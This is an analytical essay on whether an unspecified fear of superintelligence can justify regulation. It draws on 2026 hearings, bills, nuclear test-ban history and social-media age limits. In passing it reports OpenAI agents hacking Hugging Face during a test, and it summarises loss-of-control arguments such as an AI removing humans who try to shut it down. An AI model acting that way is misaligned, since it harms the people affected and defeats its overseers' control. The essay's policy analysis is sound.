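# Fear of superintelligence and precautionary regulation without a specified catastrophe

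## What the question asks

Superintelligence is an AI system that would far exceed the best humans at almost every cognitive task. By most accounts, none exists yet. Some AI companies are openly trying to build one, and some researchers and politicians want governments to restrict or stop them because they think such a system could end human control of the world or kill everyone. Others ask how exactly it would do that. Many who give this warning have no single answer, and some say nobody could have one. Legislators have to decide whether to act on the warning.

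The New York City Council heard nearly this dispute in October 2026. Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, reported the testimony of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic the month before. Coxon thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI", and said that extinction could follow. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, then asked a panel of company executives to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer, who heads policy development at OpenAI, said "I don't know", and added that it made no difference whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, since none of those was acceptable. A council can't learn from that answer what to inspect or forbid.

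Journalists have also asked the sceptic's question. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asks it almost word for word and describes two broad paths, in which people could either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* takes the sceptical side, arguing that killing every human would not be easy, even for a machine that set out to do it.

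### What superintelligence means

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable a system must be. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told senators in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that the companies want systems that are better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. Sanders and Casar, two members of Congress who want to ban superintelligence, set a lower threshold in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks. That includes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system roughly as capable as a person in most areas. The difference matters for the argument because someone can believe that a vastly superior system would be uncontrollable without believing the same of one that is merely our equal.

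Some researchers expect humans to lose control of a superintelligence for two reasons. Its goals may differ from ours, and, as New Humanist explains, almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and remove obstacles. Humans could be both a resource and an obstacle. Kokotajlo expects people to depend on explanations that AI systems write for them, so they might also lose track of what a superintelligence was doing.

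Others see an engineering problem. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, cites Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who thinks AI companies can learn to prevent incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The disagreement is mostly about systems that nobody has built, and there is some common ground about today's. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, concluded that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

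Official American usage has made the word "superintelligence" ambiguous. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that for now the two terms mean the same thing under the order. The statutory definition, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, so a program that suggests films would presumably qualify. The usage may spread beyond government. Trump has said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, will soon make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). The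 dispute about extinction concerns only the older, technical sense, which is the only sense used below.

### Four levels of specificity

People who call AI dangerous can be making quite different kinds of claims. One way to sort these claims is by how specific they are, from a harm with a known victim to a bare sense that something powerful is unsafe to have around.

**Observed harm** is damage that has already happened to identifiable people, such as drivers injured when their brakes failed. In AI, Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that at a US Capitol event, the physicist Max Tegmark described meeting Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot. The death has already happened, though people can still argue about how far the chatbot was to blame.

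With a **specified mechanism**, the harm has not happened yet, but someone can describe the steps that would cause it and others can check them. For example, an engineer who finds a crack in a bridge can calculate the load at which the bridge will give way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP that an out-of-control AI system might, for example, bring about a nuclear war, partly by hacking into early-warning systems. A government could check this worry by examining how its early-warning systems are connected and what a false alarm would set off.

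A **named outcome** is an end result stated without the steps that lead to it. A surveyor may say that a neglected house is going to fall down without knowing which beam will fail first. The best-known AI case is the one-sentence statement of 2023, in which hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies asked governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison is a little awkward because people know roughly how a pandemic or a nuclear war kills, and the statement doesn't explain how AI would.

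The next level down is **unspecified danger**, the claim that something much more capable than us may be dangerous, with no account of the steps or the end result. For example, a walker at night hears something very large moving among the trees and turns back without knowing what it is or what it would do. Tegmark made the same point about AI at the Capitol event when he told his audience to visit the Washington zoo and ask who was in the cages. He was referring to the advantage intelligence has given humans over other animals, but he did not say what a smarter machine would do to humans or how.

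Speakers move between the levels, sometimes within a minute. After discussing hacked warning systems, Russell suggested that a more advanced AI might act in ways beyond our understanding, such as removing oxygen from the atmosphere. He then said that chimpanzees, if asked how humans could wipe them out, probably couldn't give all the right answers. Showing that early-warning systems are secure would answer the first of these claims but not the last, and finding the hacking story plausible is not a reason to accept the point about chimpanzees.

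A claim's level is also no evidence of whether it is true, since the engineer may have miscalculated and the walker may really have heard a bear.

A **concrete scenario** is a step-by-step account of how a catastrophe would come about, naming actors, means and victims. Readers can easily mistake a vivid scenario for a specified mechanism. Brumfiel retells a famous attempt at a concrete scenario, in which an AI asked to make paper clips builds a factory, begins to mine iron ore on a huge scale, meets humans who try to shut it down, and gets rid of them. He concedes that it "sounds kind of silly". The larger problem is that the story doesn't explain how the AI gets rid of the humans, which is the step the sceptic was asking about. A fuller version could supply a pathogen and a laboratory, but it would contain a specified mechanism only if someone could check those steps.

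### Attention, rules and justification

People often ask whether fear of superintelligence "works" as a basis for policy. This conflates three questions: whether a fear without a specified catastrophe can win attention and support, whether it can produce binding rules, and whether it should produce them.

A British example shows how the answers can differ. In September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel put forward a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The case for it in PoliticsHome rests mainly on a named outcome, that if anyone builds such a system with anything like today's methods, "nobody will control it once it exists". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill, though it was considering narrower measures against risks to national security. So the fear was enough to bring a bill before Parliament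 but not enough to carry it into law. Neither fact shows whether the ban was a good idea. Someone who thinks it was will see a failure of government, while someone who shares New Humanist's worry that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and regret it later may see Parliament behaving sensibly.

Support for regulation is hard to interpret. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the American midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and adds that the shape of any legislation is still unclear. The poll is good evidence that AI had become a voting issue, but rather weak evidence that voters were afraid of superintelligence. Its result combines AI with data centers, and *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*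 (Tom's Hardware, 2026) attributes the protests against AI infrastructure mainly to electricity bills and noise, which are observed harms or close to it.

The line between binding and voluntary rules is also unclear. On the day of the renaming order, the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the President on internal controls and outside audits. Arnold & Porter warns that such promises can become more binding over time, as companies write them into contracts or as courts and insurers come to treat them as the ordinary standard of care. Fear that at first leads only to promises may therefore eventually lead to some law.

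Polls and votes can't be used to determine whether the fear *should* produce rules, because that is a question of justification. The precautionary principle is relevant to that question. It is a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is not a sufficient reason to leave a serious risk unregulated.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

A life insurer can estimate well the chance that a particular forty-year-old will die next year without knowing how he might die, because it has records of many other forty-year-olds. The outcome is named, but the mechanism is not. So "you cannot say how" is not a decisive objection on its own. However, a forecaster of superintelligence has no such record of past cases.

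Superintelligence is a case of **deep uncertainty**, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model of how they arise. Legislators therefore cannot weigh its risks the way they weigh a hazard with known odds. If a hazard kills one person in 100,000 each year, the council of a city of eight million can expect about 80 deaths a year and compare that with the cost of preventing them.

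It seems to meet every condition. People disagree about the outcomes: Axios notes that some mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. They also disagree about the probabilities. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 10 to 25 percent, while Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks an asteroid strike is more likely. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and probably the best-known scientist to warn of the danger, says 10 to 20 percent, but also says that anyone who offers such a figure "is really just making a wild guess".

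There is no agreed model either. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building it with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Huang sees containment as something companies get better at with practice. They disagree about what kind of problem this is, rather than about which numbers to put into a shared calculation.

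Surveys of experts help only a little. New Humanist reports a 2023 survey whose median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that superintelligence, if achieved, will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment within a hundred years. Scher, citing a survey by the research group AI Impacts, gives a median of "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone if people keep building it. The second outcome is narrower and should be less likely, yet it has the higher figure. The numbers probably depend a good deal on the wording of the question or the summary of the answer.

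Dwyer's reply to the New York council suggests one way to act without an exact probability. If every probability from 1 to 20 percent is unacceptable, a legislator does not need to decide which is right. This is reasonable, but it leaves open what to do if the true figure is far below 1 percent, as LeCun believes.

### Regulation and prohibition

Regulation lets an activity continue on conditions, such as a licence, a test or a duty to report, while prohibition forbids it. Russell wants a licensing regime for AI like those for aviation, medicine and the water supply. Some proposals contain both regulation and prohibition. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also set up a Cabinet-level department to police the rest of the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

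Fear and regulation may need different degrees of specificity. Testers have to know what to test for. The White House accord, for instance, calls for companies to monitor their models' capabilities in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, where people can describe at least some of the steps to harm. Someone who fears a danger nobody has thought of can't tell an inspector what to check. Brumfiel similarly says that engineers don't really understand how training produces its results, which makes it hard to know where to regulate. A duty to report requires less specificity, since a company can disclose an odd incident before anyone knows what it means. A licensing authority can require the developer to show that a system is safe, but it then has to say what evidence would be enough.

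A ban can be drafted without any account of the harm, because it only has to describe the thing banned. But it requires people to give up more than a safety test does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to bring superintelligence to public notice, told New Humanist that every path to a really great future for humanity must pass through superintelligence sooner or later. If he is even partly right, a permanent ban would deprive people of a great deal, and they can fairly ask for a better reason than the zoo. An unspecific fear may thus be easier to write into a ban than into a safety test, but harder to use as a justification for the ban.

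A temporary ban falls somewhere in between. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes a public statement, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, that asks for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. This works somewhat like a licensing requirement, because development could go ahead once it met a standard that no developer has yet met.

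## The claim that regulation follows named harms: nuclear testing and social media

People who doubt that fear of superintelligence will produce binding law often cite two precedents. They say governments stopped testing nuclear weapons in the open air once parents learned that fallout was getting into their children's bones, and began to set age limits for social media once families could describe what it had done to a son or daughter. They expect legislators to wait on superintelligence because nobody can describe a similar harm from it.

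The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legislatures act on a problem only when someone can show them a cause, a victim and somebody responsible.
2. An unspecified danger has none of these.
3. So fear of an unspecified danger will not produce law.

The conclusion follows if the first premise has no exceptions. If the premise only describes what usually happens, fear without a specified catastrophe may still lead to laws, but rarely or slowly.

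The second premise is weaker than it looks. People who fear superintelligence without knowing what it would do can still name who is trying to build it, since several companies have announced that they are. Legislators therefore have somebody to summon, as the New York council did. But people with this fear still cannot name a victim or explain what would happen between the machine's completion and the harm.

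Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, gives a moderate version of the sceptic's case. He accepts that a pause in AI development may be advisable, but wants to be sure that the fears behind it rest "on more than speculation". He argues that regulators can weigh identifiable harms such as deepfakes and surveillance against AI's benefits and, if necessary, ban the technology responsible, as they did with leaded petrol and with the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damaged the ozone layer. For harms that nobody can foresee, he recommends small-scale experiments, which might reveal them while the damage is still limited. CFCs fit his argument less neatly than leaded petrol, because the United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, based on a chemical mechanism, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole.

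Gans mostly discusses what governments should do, not what they will do, but he mentions an episode that fits the prediction above. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and he could see no sign that any of them did. This is weak evidence because it is only one letter.

### Causes, victims and culprits

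Much of the theory behind the first premise comes from the political scientist Deborah Stone's article "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). She argued that people put up with bad conditions as long as they blame them on nature or fate, and begin to demand a policy when somebody persuades them that human beings caused the conditions and could change them.

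*Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, summarises Stone's four kinds of causal story. In an accidental story, nobody is at fault, as with a hurricane. In an intentional story, someone knowingly did harm, such as a company that chose profit over controlling its pollution. In a mechanical story, the harm comes through a machine or an organisation that carries out somebody's will. In an inadvertent story, people acted on purpose but caused harm they did not intend.

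The two broad paths to disaster that Axios described fit this scheme fairly well. The harm would be intentional if people turned a powerful AI into a weapon, and inadvertent if its makers lost control of it. Legislators have plenty of practice with inadvertent harms, from collapsed buildings to contaminated food. But Stone's theory explains how conditions that people already suffer from come to be seen as somebody's fault, and superintelligence has not yet caused any such condition.

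Stone also thought that the sides in a political dispute choose their causal stories strategically, because the winning story determines who has to pay or change. A story can therefore win without being correct. If she is right, the first premise requires only that legislators believe in a cause, not that the cause has been proved.

A second body of work deals with timing. A focusing event is a visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* covers four types: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come, in a particular place or community, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. For example, the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and the next year Congress passed an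 oil pollution law after well over a decade of deadlock.

Birkland's definition suits people who fear superintelligence better than the first premise does, because an event can qualify by showing that greater harm is possible. But someone must still be able to point to the event. Focusing events also operate differently at different times and in different policy areas, according to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry.

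Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink found in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) that international campaigns did best on two kinds of issue, legal equality of opportunity and bodily harm to vulnerable people. Campaigns about bodily harm did especially well when a short, clear causal chain led to whoever was responsible. The standard case is a prisoner tortured by police. *New human rights issues understanding their contentious rise*, a journal article that draws on their work, adds that in most successful human rights campaigns the perpetrator has been a state, and the violation has usually involved death, torture or discrimination. Superintelligence fits this pattern poorly because, although the feared harm is bodily, the causal chain is long and nobody can describe its middle steps.

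At least one case is awkward for all three theories. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter asks why humanitarian campaigners set out to ban "killer robots", weapons that did not yet exist and that the public had barely heard of. They could have campaigned against depleted uranium munitions, which people say have damaged the health of thousands in war zones. The campaigners still got governments to discuss killer robots at the United Nations, even though the weapons had not yet harmed anyone.

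Those talks did not produce a treaty. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, reports that by December 2021, after eight years of discussion, governments had found almost no common ground and barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks. A defender of the first premise could say that this is what happens when a campaign has no victims to show. Trager's explanation is that some powerful states expect these weapons to be useful and would not accept the intrusive monitoring that a ban would need. The case suggests that a danger can reach the agenda without a victim, but it doesn't settle whether the lack of victims prevented a treaty.

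### The Collingridge dilemma

Sceptics tend to offer the first premise as a reason to wait for evidence. If it is true, it could as easily be a reason for alarm, because a technology may be hard to change by the time it has harmed people.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made this point in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his short version of the first half: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The second half is that once the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. A new technology is easy to redirect while few people use it, but it hasn't existed long enough for its effects to be clear. By the time they are, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and will defend it.

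*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, checks this dilemma against about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but less severe than it sounds. Regulation usually lags, as when Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. But it tended to catch up, mainly because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory still emits known chemicals, and chemists can work out where those will go.

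The article also describes technologies that regulators have kept fairly safe without being able to trace every route to disaster. One is nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the worst case of his dilemma. A reactor can fail through combinations of faults that nobody has listed, so engineers added several independent layers of protection so that a failure in one need not spread. According to the article, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected death toll is zero. Regulators could name the outcome they wanted to prevent, a release of radioactive material, but had only an incomplete account of how it might happen. This is more detail than the fourth level of specificity includes, though less than the first premise seems to require.

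This record offers little reassurance about superintelligence, for two reasons. First, regulation can catch up only if the damage builds slowly and can be reversed, a point the article makes about environmental harm. If humans permanently lost control, regulation could not catch up afterwards. Second, the article lists technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest to manage, and that description fits AI very well.

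More knowledge might also help less than one would hope. The same article recounts work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish can be taken without ruining the stock. Political pressure pushes officials to assume that a larger catch is safe, and the fleet takes too many fish. On this account, legislators may fail to act even when scientists have told them about the harm, because some uncertainty nearly always remains to be exploited.

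Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars constantly cite the dilemma and neglect the remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, so that they would not depend on any one of them, and to prefer technologies whose mistakes people could correct. For that reason, he preferred a system of many small units to one of a few very large ones. A government could follow this advice without predicting a particular harm, but it would have to care about reversibility before it had seen an injury, and the first premise implies that governments don't.

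### Fallout and the test ban

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed even though their harm was already well known. American atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, killing an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production. Its inspectors would have access everywhere, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working.

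The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, destroying the bombs first and agreeing on controls afterwards. Trager notes that it also rejected strict monitoring and sanctions. The commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

This harm had been observed on an enormous scale, and everybody knew who had built the bombs and how they killed. The failure doesn't refute the first premise, which is only that a named harm is necessary for law. But it should make us doubt the conclusion people often draw from that premise, that campaigners who can name a harm will get their law.

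Nuclear testing became a public issue of its own eight years later. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed would be nearly inert fed the reaction. Radioactive coral dust fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, which had stayed outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

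Castle Bravo fits Birkland's definition closely. It was sudden, it struck an identifiable group of people, and the Japanese public and government learned of it at about the same time, when the boat came home two weeks later. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. In April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Even so, a treaty took nine more years.

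In those years the worry spread from people near the explosions to people everywhere, mostly because of strontium-90, a radioactive isotope the explosions produced. Wind carries it around the world and rain washes it onto pasture. Cows eat the grass and children drink the milk. Because strontium chemically resembles calcium, the children's bodies build it into growing bones and teeth, where it emits radiation for decades. Scientists could check each of these steps, so the harm had a fully specified mechanism.

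The baby-tooth survey in St. Louis measured how much strontium from nuclear fallout children had absorbed. A committee of scientists and local residents started it in December 1958, with a physician, Louise Reiss, as director. Children lose their milk teeth at six or seven, but the teeth take up most of their strontium while they are forming, before birth and in the first year or so of life, so the strontium in a tooth reflects the fallout around the time the child was born. Parents sent in teeth with a card giving the date of birth, where the mother had lived during pregnancy, and whether the baby had drunk breast milk or formula. Researchers grouped the teeth by these details and measured the strontium in each group. The committee eventually collected about 320,000 teeth.

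Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. Children born around the end of 1954 had roughly four times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born at the start of the 1950s. A more famous figure is that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much as children born in 1950. That figure can't have influenced the treaty, because governments signed it before the children born in 1963 had shed any baby teeth to test.

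The survey measured exposure, but no one could identify a child whose leukaemia had come from fallout. Experts disagreed sharply about how many such children there were. The chemist Linus Pauling expected testing to cause a great many cancers and birth defects. Willard Libby, a chemist on the US Atomic Energy Commission, replied that the doses were small next to natural background radiation. Both accepted that strontium reached the bones. The public was therefore reacting to a well-understood mechanism with effects of uncertain size, and to the undisputed injuries of one fishing crew.

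### Why the treaty allowed underground tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground testing legal. This gives some support to the claim that regulation follows named harms, since the treaty banned the tests that put strontium in milk and allowed most other tests.

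The treaty's text supports that reading. The treaty also bans underground explosions that send radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that carries them out, and its preamble says the parties wish to end the contamination of the human environment by radioactive substances. But the preamble also says they seek an end to all test explosions, so fallout was not their only stated concern.

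Verification explains the same boundary about as well. A country could detect an atmospheric test from a distance by sampling the air. In 1963 it could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans insisted on inspecting suspicious sites. By early that year they were asking for seven inspections annually, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. A treaty limited to tests that each side could detect from outside needed no inspectors. The clause about debris also fits this account, since foreigners can collect and analyse debris that crosses a border.

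Neither explanation fully accounts for the ban on tests in outer space. An explosion far from Earth would have put hardly any fallout into milk, and it would have been difficult to detect before the United States launched its first satellites for the purpose in October 1963. The negotiators presumably also wanted to slow the arms race for its own sake.

Timing gives a better test, because the harm had been public knowledge for years. President Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made a similar offer in September 1961, and their governments made another in August 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected all three but accepted in July 1963. Scientists had not discovered anything about strontium in the previous eleven months that would explain the change. In October 1962, however,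 the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy and Khrushchev afterwards wanted some agreement with each other. Khrushchev's quarrel with China, which was working on its own bomb and opposed the treaty, probably mattered too.

In a televised address that July, Kennedy gave four reasons for the treaty: it would reduce tension, free the world from the dangers of fallout, help keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, and limit the arms race. When discussing fallout, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones. A president recommending a treaty uses whatever arguments he has, so the speech is better evidence of what he thought would persuade the public than of why he signed.

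Another, less flattering explanation is that the treaty hardly limited the powerful. Trager observes that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". The United States moved its nuclear tests underground and carried out more of them after 1963 than before. The ban was a greater burden for countries that had yet to develop their weapons, and France and China refused to sign.

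The evidence suggests that fallout created the public demand for a ban and made a partial one worth having. If people had objected only to the arms race, a treaty that moved the tests underground would have given them very little. But fallout does not explain why agreement came in 1963 rather than 1959, and the difficulty of verifying a ban on underground tests explains their omission at least as well as fallout does. The case supports a weaker claim than the sceptic's, namely that when a law does come, its content is likely to follow whatever harm people could name. That may matter for AI, because once the treaty had ended most of the fallout, the public largely lost interest in testing and the weapons went on improving.

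### Social media and the age limits

People felt a general unease about social media long before their worries became specific. Through the 2010s they worried about shortened attention spans, bullying, false news and loneliness, and often felt that so much time on a phone could not be good for a child. American law had protected the personal data of children under 13 since 1998, before the main platforms existed, but hardly any law dealt with how the platforms might affect children's health.

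In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken from Facebook. One 2019 slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The company objected that the figure came only from girls who already had such problems, and that on most of the other issues in its surveys, more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The research relied on teenagers' beliefs about what caused their distress, which are poor evidence of the actual causes. These weaknesses made little political difference, because the company had apparently known about a harm and carried on. In Stone's terms, the story had changed from inadvertent to intentional.

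Trager also cites the leaked documents as evidence that Facebook knowingly used algorithms that promoted content likely to make people angry, because they best protected its shrinking market share. This damage to public life had a named cause and culprit, as the damage to teenage girls did, but legislators have done far less about it. Keck and Sikkink would probably have predicted this, because the harm was political polarisation across a country rather than injury to vulnerable individuals.

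The harms attributed to social media included individual deaths. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after viewing a large amount of material about suicide and self-harm. In September 2022 a coroner found that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, and that the content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. Her father campaigned for the Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023. The Act requires platforms to protect children from such material.

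In the United States, much of the pressure has come through the courts. Federal law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the families' lawyers have focused on design features such as endless feeds and videos that play automatically. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were for children. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a young woman's lawsuit over her compulsive use of their products as a child, and awarded her about $6 million. Both companies said they would appeal.

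Congress has been slower. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill that would have given platforms a duty of care towards children. By then senators had the leaked research, and Meta's chief executive had apologised to bereaved parents at a hearing. Supporters could name a cause, victims and a culprit, but the bill still died in the House of Representatives.

Australia went furthest, setting a minimum age of 16 for holding an account on the main platforms. Its parliament passed the law in November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars if they fail to take reasonable steps to keep younger children from holding accounts, but children and parents face no penalty. The government said in January 2026 that companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Other governments, including those of Denmark, France,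 Malaysia and Spain, have announced or begun to legislate age limits.

Families who had lost children lobbied for the Australian law, but a book also had a good deal of influence. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia and an early advocate, has said that his wife read *The Anxious Generation* (2024), by the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt, and told him that he had better do something. Haidt bases his causal claim on graphs of trends across whole populations of teenagers, not on a named victim, though most parents probably have a particular child in mind when they read it.

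The Australian law also illustrates both halves of the Collingridge dilemma. Gans wrote in June 2024 that there was "no simple regulatory solution" to the harm social media might be doing to children, because the platforms were already everywhere. Less than six months later, Australia's parliament adopted a simple age limit of 16. The law took accounts away from children whose friendships partly depended on them, and some of those children soon found ways round it. The same limit in 2008 would have caused almost no disruption, but nobody then could have given a good reason for it.

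### Naming a harm without proving it

Researchers still disagree about whether social media has made teenagers in general less happy. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Even this small association might not be causal, since unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

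Studies that better isolate cause and effect do find some harm, though mostly in adults. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had it with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet. Students' mental health got somewhat worse after Facebook arrived. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of adult users to leave Facebook for four weeks. Those who left reported being slightly happier, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and knew less about the news. Neither study provides much evidence about how TikTok affects 13-year-olds.

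A 2023 review by the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that the literature did not show that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. This is compatible with serious harm to some children, because an average can stay nearly flat while a minority suffers badly. A coroner's inquiry into one death addresses a different question from a study of a whole generation.

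None of this kept legislators from acting. More than 140 Australian academics and other experts signed an open letter against the age limit in October 2024, arguing among other things that it was too blunt, and parliament passed the limit the next month. In 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, had argued for action on the grounds that the evidence did not allow anyone to conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. His argument requires products to be shown to be safe, which is the standard that people who fear superintelligence want to apply to AI. Social media regulation is therefore partly an example of precaution, though sceptics use it to show that legislators wait for harm.

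A legislature may be satisfied with a harm that people can name and find plausible, but an American court may want proof if the law restricts speech. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, because games count as speech under the American constitution and the state could not show that they caused children to behave aggressively. Several federal judges have also blocked state age limits for social media on free-speech grounds, although in August 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Mississippi's law to take effect while the challenge to it continued.

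The nuclear testing and social media cases therefore have less in common than the sceptic's argument suggests. Scientists agreed on how fallout harms people but disagreed about how many it would hurt, whereas the people injured in the social media case are easy to find and the dispute is about what injured them. Legislatures and governments eventually acted in both cases, so they seem able to act when either the mechanism or the number of victims is disputed. Superintelligence does differ from both cases, because it has no victims.

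### Two cases that began with a delay

Even if the sceptic's account of both histories were accurate, they could not establish the first premise. People cite nuclear testing and social media because they are well-known examples of regulation that arrived after the damage. Anyone who chooses cases this way will find that damage always comes first, even if other regulations came before any damage.

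A fairer test would also look at harms that people named clearly but governments left alone. The cases above include a few, such as depleted uranium, the effect of angry content on politics, and the atomic bomb in 1946. Leaded petrol is another. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in the 1920s, but the United States did not begin to phase it out until the 1970s. These cases are compatible with the first premise, but they make it less useful. They suggest that whether governments regulate a named harm often depends on other things, such as the interests of a powerful state or industry, or whether anybody can check compliance.

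Cases in which governments restricted a technology before it had injured anyone could refute the premise. If there are none, the sceptic's rule looks strong, even if the usual examples support it badly. If there are only a few, it might still hold as a rule of thumb, and it would then matter whether the people who wrote those restrictions had identified a specific mechanism of harm or were acting on a vaguer concern.

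## Technologies restricted before anyone was hurt

Governments and scientists have restricted several technologies that had not yet injured anyone, so the sceptic's rule has exceptions. Most of these restrictions were based on a specified mechanism of harm, though, and examples where nobody could describe the steps leading to the harm are harder to find.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. To copy the new molecules they usually put them into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Peterson (2010) recounts in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to give these bacteria genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can turn human cells in a dish cancerous. Microbiologists who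 heard about the plan urged him to drop it, and in early 1972 he did.

Two years later, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to hold back as well, by putting off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues worried that altered *E. coli* might pass its new genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease, and that these might spread among people. They described the concern as one of "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

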